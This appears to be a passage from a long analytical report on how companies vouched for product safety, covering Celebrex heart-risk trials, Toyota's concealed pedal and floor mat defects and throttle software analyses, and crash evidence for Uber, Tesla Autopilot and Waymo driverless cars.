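The withdrawal of Vioxx immediately raised the question of whether Celebrex had the same effect. Some evidence suggested that Celebrex was safer. In his testimony, Psaty described an observational study in which people on ordinary doses of Vioxx had 50% more heart attacks than people on Celebrex. But the study did not show whether Celebrex was worse than taking nothing. In the autumn of 2004, Pfizer said that its completed studies showed no increased heart risk.

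Within three months, a placebo-controlled trial called APC contradicted that assurance. APC tested whether Celebrex would prevent bowel polyps, as APPROVe had done for Vioxx, and investigators stopped treatment in December 2004 because of cardiovascular events. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* describes the evidence on Celebrex as conflicting, but in APC the risk rose with the dose. Patients taking 400 mg a day had about 2.3 times the placebo group's rate of heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death, and those taking 800 mg had about 3.4 times. Only the result for the higher dose was statistically significant.

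Pfizer also had older evidence against its claim. Early in 2005 it acknowledged that an unpublished 1999 trial in people with Alzheimer's disease had found more heart problems on Celebrex than on placebo. The trial was small and would not have justified withdrawing the drug on its own, but because of it Pfizer could not truthfully say that its completed studies showed no sign of harm. The drug's makers had already reported selectively on its main selling point, an advantage in preventing ulcers. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010), a review that found withheld or selectively reported results across 40 medical conditions, includes a large Celebrex trial whose authors published six months of data. The full 12 months had shown no such advantage.

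The FDA let Celebrex stay on sale with the agency's most prominent form of warning, and required Pfizer to run a long-term safety trial. Pfizer paid for the trial, called PRECISION, and the Cleveland Clinic ran it. Its leader, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, had served on the FDA's Vioxx panel in February 2001 and co-written an article that August calling for a trial of this kind. Investigators randomly assigned 24,081 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to Celebrex, naproxen or ibuprofen. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death.

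In the results, published in 2016, the outcome occurred in 2.3% of patients on Celebrex, 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The hazard ratio for Celebrex was 0.93 against naproxen (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.13) and 0.85 against ibuprofen (0.70 to 1.04). PRECISION was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a drug is worse than its comparator by more than a margin set in advance. Nissen and his colleagues had required the upper end of each interval to be no higher than 1.33. Both were well below that, so Celebrex passed.

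The result is also hard to reconcile with Merck's old explanation. If naproxen prevented 80% of heart attacks, Celebrex would have had to prevent almost as many to match it. Nearly half of PRECISION's patients also took low-dose aspirin, which could have hidden some benefit from naproxen but is unlikely to have hidden one that large.

The PRECISION trial had serious weaknesses. Patients took an average of only about 209 mg of Celebrex a day, roughly half the lower dose in the APC trial, so PRECISION provides little evidence about the doses that had caused alarm. Most patients had osteoarthritis, and doctors could not exceed the Celebrex dose approved for that condition, although they could increase the doses of naproxen and ibuprofen.

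The other weakness was dropout. About 69% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug during the trial, and 27% left follow-up early. When patients stop treatment, the groups become more alike, which makes it easier for a harmful drug to pass a non-inferiority trial. Nissen and his colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that counted only events during treatment or shortly afterwards. The hazard ratios were much the same, at 0.90 against naproxen and 0.81 against ibuprofen. This was the stricter analysis here, but the same way of counting had made Vioxx look safer in its Alzheimer's trials, so readers need to see both analyses in each case.

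PRECISION supports a narrow assurance, that Celebrex at about 200 mg a day is no worse for the heart than ordinary doses of naproxen or ibuprofen. It does not show that the drug is harmless, since the trial had no placebo group and the older painkillers may carry risks of their own. It also does not justify Pfizer's broader claim in 2004, which the company made without this evidence and when an unpublished trial suggested otherwise. Less is known about what Pfizer's scientists privately believed, partly because no one has examined the company's files as thoroughly as Merck's. Waxman's committee received no documents from Pfizer about Celebrex, and he wrote that he could not judge whether Merck's practices were better or worse than its competitors'.

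## Toyota's assurances about pedals, floor mats and throttle software

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus ES350 sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. A dealer had fitted the car with a rubber floor mat made for a larger model, and the mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Many other owners of Toyota and Lexus cars had reported unintended acceleration. Over the next few months Toyota assured the American public that a recall over floor mats had dealt with the cause, and that the electronic system controlling the throttle was not to blame. Toyota later admitted that the first assurance was misleading. No one has shown that the second was false, but the engineering behind it was weaker than Toyota and the US government suggested.

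### How an electronic throttle works

The throttle is a valve that lets air into the engine, and opening it further produces more power. In older cars, a cable connected it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics in the Camry starting with the 2002 model year. Two sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal and send the readings to a computer. Software calculates how far the throttle should open, and a small motor moves the valve. Other sensors measure the valve's actual position so the software can correct it.

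NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes several safeguards that Toyota built in. If one pedal sensor fails, a "limp home" mode stops the throttle opening more than about 15 degrees beyond idle. If either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, the computer cuts fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute, even if the throttle is open. The software keeps spare copies of important values in case memory becomes corrupted. A watchdog timer restarts the computer if the software stops responding, and a second processor checks the main one.

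The driver can also brake, shift to neutral or switch off the engine. NASA found no electrical fault that could disable the brakes. But pumping them while the throttle is wide open uses up the vacuum that assists them, so the driver has to push much harder.

None of the electronic safeguards helps when a mat traps the pedal or the pedal sticks, because the pedal really is down and the sensors and software are working correctly. Some cars have a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes firmly, but the Lexus in San Diego did not.

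### The "root cause" and what Toyota's staff knew

In 2007, two years before the crash, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was investigating the same Lexus model. Toyota's engineers found in tests that this and other models had design features that made a floor mat more likely to trap the accelerator pedal, such as no gap between a fully pressed pedal and the floor. Toyota did not share the results. It agreed to recall 55,000 mats but no cars, and a Toyota employee celebrated in an internal email that the company had avoided more than $100 million in "unnecessary costs". These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota accepted as true in 2014.

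After the San Diego crash, Toyota agreed to recall the eight models that NHTSA named. Its engineers knew that other models had the same weakness. The Corolla and the Venza had no gap under the pedal, and one internal document described a gap of 10 millimetres or less as "high risk". An engineer who ran the tests listed the Corolla, one of Toyota's best-selling cars, among the three worst models, but the recall did not include it.

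Toyota also knew of a separate defect, a plastic in one supplier's pedals that could make them stick when partly pressed. European customers had reported sticking pedals in 2008 and early 2009, and Toyota had changed the part in new European cars. On 5 October 2009 it ordered the same change for the United States as an "urgent" measure, but on 21 October engineers and managers cancelled the order. They told staff to inform the factories orally and write nothing down. Toyota admitted that it did this to keep NHTSA from learning about the sticking pedals.

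Toyota's public statements over the next two months contrast sharply with its internal records:

| Date in 2009 | Public statement | Inside Toyota |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | There was "no evidence to support" theories of causes other than floor mats | On 17 November an employee wrote that it was "increasingly difficult" to maintain that mats were the only confirmed problem |
| 25 November | "We're very, very confident that we have addressed this issue" | The next day managers barred improvements against mat trapping in most models outside the recall, fearing they would look like an admission |
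| 10 December | Toyota was "highly confident" that it had addressed "the root cause" | The same day it reissued the pedal change, labelled "minor" so that NHTSA would not notice |
| 23 December | Toyota had "absolutely not minimized public awareness of any defect" | Managers had refused to let the US sales company send dealers a bulletin about sticking pedals |

In January 2010, as reporters and NHTSA asked about further cases, Toyota recalled the sticking pedals and added the Corolla, Venza and Highlander to the floor mat recall. It then told the public and Congress that it had first learned of sticking pedals in the United States in October 2009, although it had received reports of them that August.

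Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2014), Toyota admitted misleading consumers by concealing and making deceptive statements about both defects. It paid $1.2 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop a wire fraud charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the judge who accepted the deal described a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct" and urged prosecutors to pursue the individuals responsible.

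The cancelled order is the strongest evidence of deception rather than overconfidence, because people who believe they have dealt with a risk do not withdraw an urgent repair to keep a regulator from noticing it. But some of the people who spoke for Toyota may not have known about the deception. One employee attended a January 2010 presentation to NHTSA that played down the European cases, and read the original reports only afterwards. He reportedly exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

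The recall addressed a real danger, and sticking pedals seem to have been a milder one. None of the sticking pedals reported to NHTSA appeared to have opened the throttle fully, according to the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 study by a committee of 16 experts. But Toyota had claimed to have found the root cause of unwanted acceleration in general. That claim was doubtful even apart from the defects Toyota was hiding, because NHTSA thought most complaints came from drivers who had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

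The agreement covers only pedals and floor mats. Toyota's admissions are a reason to check its other statements carefully, but they are not evidence of a fault in the electronics.

### NASA's search for an electronic cause

In November 2009 Toyota's American vice president, Irv Miller, told ABC News that the company had "no indication whatsoever" of a malfunction in the throttle or its electronic controls. The quotation appears in *Update Report* (2014) by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that has been highly critical of Toyota. Members of Congress questioned whether NHTSA had the expertise to check such a claim, and in 2010 the regulator asked NASA for help.

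NASA's team began with drivers' complaints to NHTSA. Of the 426,911 complaints the agency had received since 2000 about all makes of car, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, including 3,054 in Toyota's vehicles. The team concentrated on the 2005 Camry, and Toyota gave the team access to designs, engineers and source code. Over about four months in 2010, software specialists ran automated checks on more than 280,000 lines of code and built models of how the program behaved. Other engineers introduced electrical faults into test rigs and cars, and exposed six Camrys, all bought from owners who had complained, to much stronger radio interference than normal certification tests use.

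The engineers found no electronic cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. Interference made some engines slow down or stall, but engine speed rose only when they injected a signal directly into two isolated pedal wires, at a strength no car would encounter. They still described two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording an error. Two faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal, or the main processor's software could malfunction without the second processor detecting it.

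NASA had good evidence against the sensor explanation. Engineers found a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal of metal, connecting the two sensor signals in a faulty pedal from one complainant's car. In some conditions this fault disabled the limp-home mode, although releasing the pedal still closed the throttle. Runaway acceleration would have required a second, very specific fault. If such pairs of faults were happening on the road, single faults should have been much more common, and most would have left error codes and led to repairs. The warranty records showed no such pattern.

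That reasoning works less well for software, because a malfunction may leave no trace after the driver restarts the car. NASA reported only that its tools found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. It added that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the lack of proof that the electronics were at fault "does not vindicate the system".

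According to Work Truck, US transportation secretary Ray LaHood went further, announcing that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. An advisory panel to Toyota also wrote in the *Toyota Quality Report* that NASA and NHTSA had found no software errors that could have caused the acceleration. Neither statement included NASA's warning about what its tests could not establish.

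Toyota's own testing was also weak evidence against a rare electronic fault. The company reported 35 million miles of tests on complete systems between 2005 and 2010, but drivers of all makes reported unintended acceleration only about once in 1.4 billion miles. If every one of those reports described a real electronic fault and Toyota's cars were typical, its testers would still have had about a 97.5% chance of seeing no cases. Toyota also reported 11 million hours of module-level software tests. Even if each hour counted as 30 miles of driving, the total would be only about a quarter of the 1.4 billion miles per report.

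### The software evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

A lawsuit led to a more damaging examination of the software. In 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued, and the case went to trial in October 2013. One of their experts was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. He and his colleagues had spent about 18 months studying Toyota's code in a secure room. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out what they found.

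The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, which were all supposed to keep running. The operating system recorded which tasks were active, and a change to a single bit of that record could stop a task, which Barr called task death. He was most concerned about Task X, his name for the task that read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. If Task X died, pressing or releasing the pedal would have no effect, but another task would keep driving the throttle motor. The throttle could stay where it was, or open further if the stored throttle command was also corrupted.

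The safeguards might not catch the death of Task X. All five fail-safe modes that NASA had described were part of that task and would stop working along with it, as would most error codes. The watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks. The second processor could detect a mismatch when the driver pressed or released the brake, and then cut engine power. But if the driver was already braking when the task died, even lightly, this check worked only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few drivers would think of doing in a runaway car.

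In vehicle tests, engineers confirmed that losing Task X could have these effects. In one test, a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour accelerated beyond 90, and no safeguard intervened for 30 seconds. The tests did not measure how often tasks stop running in ordinary driving.

Barr also described several ways memory could become corrupted. A program keeps temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, and if it uses too much, it can overwrite whatever is stored nearby. Toyota had told NASA that the stack was at most 41% full. Barr calculated 94%, before counting functions that call themselves, which can use more memory each time. He attributed Toyota's lower figure to errors in its analysis, including the omission of about 350 functions. NASA had also believed that the main processor's memory had error detection and correction, hardware that catches changed bits.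 Barr found that it did not, and that Toyota kept no spare copy of the target throttle angle.

He also criticized the code's quality more broadly. The code had more than 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change, making errors hard to trace. Toyota had no system for tracking bugs and no copy of the source code for the processor that was supposed to catch failures in the main one. NASA had not seen that code either.

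Barr was testifying for people suing Toyota, but some of his evidence came from NASA's work. NASA had counted the global variables, and its analysts had complained that they had to inspect the code by hand because all tasks shared one large area of memory, which made automated checks impossible. A Toyota witness replied in a deposition that all software has bugs, and that the question was whether a bug was important. That is a fair point, but Toyota then needs evidence that its remaining bugs were unimportant.

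The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties then settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that jurors stayed to discuss the case, and that one of the lawyers involved concluded they had been ready to punish Toyota. Because of the settlement, no appeal court examined the software evidence.

### Why the cause of particular crashes stayed in doubt

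The Oklahoma jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. Barr said an undetected death of Task X met that standard, but acknowledged he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He relied largely on ruling out other explanations. Photographs showed no sign that a mat had trapped the pedal, inspectors found no mechanical fault, and another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. This evidence makes a simple mistake with the pedals less likely, but nobody found a trace of task death in the car.

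In another case, Ida Starr St. John crashed a 2005 Camry in 2009 and said that it had accelerated when she took her foot off the brake. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), a federal judge admitted much of the experts' evidence but excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested the theory and had not.

The best evidence for driver error came from crash recorders. NHTSA investigated 58 Camry crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration, and the National Research Council reviewed the results. Investigators set aside 18 crashes because the data were missing or wrong, or because the car had not accelerated unexpectedly. One of the remaining 40 involved a trapped pedal, and they attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of the 39 the recorder showed no braking,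 and in six more the driver braked only at the last second. Most of these crashes began at low speed in driveways and car parks.

This is strong evidence that driver error explains most such crashes, but not that it explains all of them. By the rule of three, electronics could still cause up to 7.5% of similar crashes even if none of these 40 involved an electronic failure. That calculation assumes the recorders were accurate, which NASA's team did not check. The 2005 Camry's recorder stored no data from before a crash, so Toyota could not use it to show which pedals Bookout or St. John had pressed.

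Task death and driver error would also cause different kinds of accidents. If task death left the throttle in its last position, a moving car could keep going, but a parked car would not leap forward unless the stored throttle command also changed. In more than two-thirds of the complaints that NHTSA could classify, the car was stationary or moving slowly when the incident began. Even if Barr was right about the Oklahoma crash, his explanation probably applies to only a minority of the complaints.

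The electronics may have contributed to pedal mistakes without malfunctioning. NHTSA's testers noticed that the 2002 Camry's accelerator felt somewhat like its brake pedal, and speculated that this might make the two harder to tell apart. Their measurements did not suggest that drivers made more mistakes in Camrys than in other cars, but the idea shows why a driver's mistake does not always rule out a problem with the design.

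### Finding no fault in software

A few tests reveal less about software than about a metal beam. A beam that holds ten tonnes and then twenty will almost certainly hold fifteen, but changing one bit can make a program do something completely different. The Camry's processor had 24 tasks, each of which could be running or dead, so there were 2^24 possible combinations, or almost 17 million. Each could occur at different speeds, with different pedals pressed and with different values in memory. Barr used this to argue that nobody could test the safeguards thoroughly. It also explains why NASA could search competently for months, find nothing, and still not rule out a fault.

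NASA's search was a strong test for defects that its tools could recognise and for circuit faults that left error codes, but a weaker one for corrupted memory. This was particularly so because the Camry lacked a protection that NASA believed it had. NASA also did not evaluate Toyota's procedures for managing hazards, which could have shown how carefully the company itself looked for such faults.

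Tests alone therefore cannot support an assurance about complex software. The builder also needs to show that no single fault can disable both a function and its safeguards, and that outsiders have checked the most important parts. Toyota fell short on both requirements. Its assurance about the throttle may have been true for practical purposes, since nobody has found a car that repeatedly produced the fault on the road, but Toyota's evidence did not justify the confidence it expressed. Its assurance about the recalls contradicted evidence it already had.

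### What the regulator could check

The National Research Council concluded in 2012, before the Oklahoma trial, that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of the electronics. The committee relied partly on NASA's study, but also on the crash recorders and thousands of complaints. Barr's criticisms of the software do not affect that other evidence in the same way as they affect NASA's study.

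But the committee called it "troubling" that NHTSA could not answer the question convincingly without NASA. NHTSA sets performance standards and looks for defects once cars are on the road. It does not supervise how companies design and test their software, whereas the US aviation regulator oversees much more closely how manufacturers verify their designs. To establish a safety defect, NHTSA must show that substantial numbers of failures have happened or are likely, and that they create an unreasonable risk. Its investigators therefore look for signs of failures among cars in use and don't try to examine every way a system could fail, so closing a case does not confirm the manufacturer's claim that the system is safe.

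Outsiders had even less information. In a critique of the government's reports, Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Barr's team saw the source code only under confidentiality agreements.

The committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ specialists in every relevant technology, so it recommended a standing panel of outside experts. It also supported putting crash recorders in all new cars, because software faults and driver mistakes may leave no physical evidence. The 2014 agreement added an independent monitor at Toyota to review whether the company's procedures kept its public safety statements accurate. But the monitor had no authority to judge whether Toyota's decisions about complying with NHTSA's safety rules were correct.

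## Uber, Tesla and Waymo and three ways of vouching for automated driving

Toyota only had to show that its cars obeyed the driver's foot, but companies that let a computer steer and brake have to give the public some other reason to feel safe. Uber relied on a trained employee in the driving seat of its test cars to pay attention and take over when the software failed. Tesla sells a system that steers and brakes, and relies on owners to follow its requirement that they keep watching the road. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel and relies on statistics comparing their crashes with those of human drivers.

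### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, was driving itself with an operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot set rules, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

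The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a speed of 44 miles an hour. Even within the braking limits that Uber had set, the car could have stopped in less than four seconds. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
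| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that Herzberg was moving across the road. It assumed instead that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

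When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, in which the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

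This design assumed an alert operator, and Uber had removed another protection. Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies had technical reasons for this, since the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it suggests that Uber gave up a useful safeguard without fully replacing it.

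Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog (2019). The remaining operator had to watch the road and report unusual events on a tablet. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works.

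A camera in the car recorded the operator, who was Uber's main safeguard, so the company could have checked how well she was doing her job. The NTSB found that Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had even given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Nobody at Uber was clearly responsible for such checks, because the test programme had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff.

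Uber's crash records may have been falsely reassuring. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its self-driving cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. These incidents provided almost no evidence about whether an operator would notice a pedestrian the software had failed to recognise, but a manager could reasonably have concluded from them that other drivers were the main danger.

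After the crash Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also planned a formal system for managing safety. The NTSB thought the organisational changes only began to address the problems.

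Uber told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). This was a weak test, since Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that crash. Volvo's braking system and the second operator are better grounds for confidence because they could also help with failures Uber had not foreseen.

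### Tesla and the driver who stops watching

Tesla's Autopilot steers automatically and adjusts the car's speed to traffic. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, but these drivers are ordinary customers, without the training or supervision that Uber's operators were supposed to have.

The danger of inattentive drivers relying on automation was well known by 2017. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a road in Williston, Florida, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. The car monitored Brown's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and in 37 minutes of Autopilot use it detected his hands for 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that this was a poor way to measure attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. In September 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to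 the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. By early 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied.

Tesla instead pointed to its crash statistics. For the first quarter of 2024 it reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot on and one for every 955,000 miles without it. It gave the US average as one crash for every 670,000 miles. Readers could easily conclude that Autopilot made driving more than ten times safer.

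Tesla chose a poor comparator, the standard against which a company measures its product's safety. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, whereas the national average covers all roads. Suppose every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once in 3 million miles on motorways and once in 500,000 miles elsewhere. Cars that do 90% of their miles on motorways will crash once in 2 million miles, and cars that do 30% there will crash once in about 670,000. The first group will look three times as safe, although it is no safer on either kind of road. The comparison also favours Tesla because its cars are newer than the average American car and drivers can switch Autopilot off when conditions become difficult.

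The two sides of the comparison also counted different crashes. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, while the national average covered crashes reported to the police. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises a long investigation of Autopilot, adds that Tesla missed even some severe crashes, for example when an impact damaged the car's antenna. Tesla's figures therefore cannot establish that Autopilot is safer than ordinary driving, though these flaws don't show that it is more dangerous. The figures also measure the driver and the software together, so they cannot establish how often drivers stop watching.

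NHTSA looked for evidence of inattention in 956 crashes. Many were irrelevant or lacked enough data, but the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In more than half of the crashes with suitable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a system that drivers could use almost anywhere with weak checks on their attention.

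In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) noted that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on drivers' attention.

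Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse the choice. The agency also knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Those crashes are weak evidence by themselves, because some of the two million cars would crash even if the remedy worked well. NHTSA's own test was more informative. Its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

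By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Carmakers can repair cars far more quickly over the internet than by having owners visit a dealer. But the figure measures how many cars received the update, and NHTSA was asking whether the update kept drivers watching the road. The agency does not appear to have announced an answer by late 2026.

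In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

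Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. It argued that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The case is unusual because McGee was pressing the accelerator, and a verdict about one crash cannot establish how dangerous Autopilot is in general. But the jury did not accept that telling drivers to pay attention freed Tesla of responsibility when a driver didn't.

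### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes much more detailed evidence than Tesla. Its cars have no human driver whose attention it needs to measure, and US law requires it to report crashes to NHTSA, including many minor ones. Its researchers take the injury and airbag crashes from those reports and compare them with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

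The researchers build the benchmark from police records and estimates of miles driven. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not motorways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they also give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. This avoids the main flaw in Tesla's comparison.

Kusano and colleagues, who are safety researchers at Waymo, used this method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper on the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark would predict. Among the eleven crash types they compared, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries.

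The results have stayed similar as the mileage has grown. Waymo gave these figures for the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to 270 million miles and reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

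The benchmark for injuries includes an adjustment that favours Waymo. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo's researchers raised the human rate to account for these. The adjustment is reasonable, but the true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66, and Waymo would still have 73% fewer injury crashes. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such adjustment. Underreporting therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

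The size of the benefit also depends on the city. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but 62% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the benchmark, which is three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.91 injury crashes per million miles. The advantage measured in one city may therefore not hold in another.

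The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another comparison, which used liability claims instead of police reports. In these claims, someone not covered by the vehicle's own insurance seeks payment for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 78 and 26 over that distance. Two injury claims are a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in injury claims was probably at least 70%. Both injury claims were still open at the time of the study.

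Swiss Re had the expertise and claims data to be a useful check, but it was also Waymo's research partner. Quartz (2026) described Waymo's research, including the work with Swiss Re, as peer reviewed, while Waymo's own page still listed a study with Swiss Re as under review.

Outsiders can test some of Waymo's findings without relying on its mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses every company's reports to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 to examine what share of driverless cars' crashes is of each type. If a company prevents most junction crashes but a smaller proportion of other crashes, junction crashes should make up a smaller share of its total. The paper finds that its results broadly agree with Waymo's mileage-based findings, although its method cannot establish how often any company's cars crash.

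The analysts Quartz cites also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo concedes that it cannot fully match the time of day at which people drive, which affects crash rates. It also concedes that no perfect comparison between human and automated driving exists, which makes its description of the results in September 2026 as "unequivocal" look too confident.

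Some critics also ask whether the average driver is the right comparison, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. This is a fair way to estimate how many injuries its taxis prevent if they replace average drivers. Someone choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car needs a stricter comparison. Swiss Re and Waymo attempted one by comparing the taxis with recent car models, and still found large reductions. Ride-hail drivers would be another useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with them in San Francisco, but the pilot it covered included only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

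### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Even a very safe car has to travel a long way before its record can show that it prevents deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that severe crashes are much rarer than minor ones, so companies need more miles to compare severe crash rates. Waymo had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators by then, enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor crash rates.

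The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people were killed on US roads in 2018. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, or roughly 100 million miles for every 1.1 deaths. By the rule of three, a company would need about 270 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.1 per 100 million) to be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher than the national average. Even with no deaths, Kusano and colleagues' 56.7 million miles could only have ruled out death rates almost five times that average or higher.

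Waymo's latest total is 270 million miles, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blames Waymo for that crash, but its statistics count crashes regardless of fault, as the human figures do. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 430 million miles.

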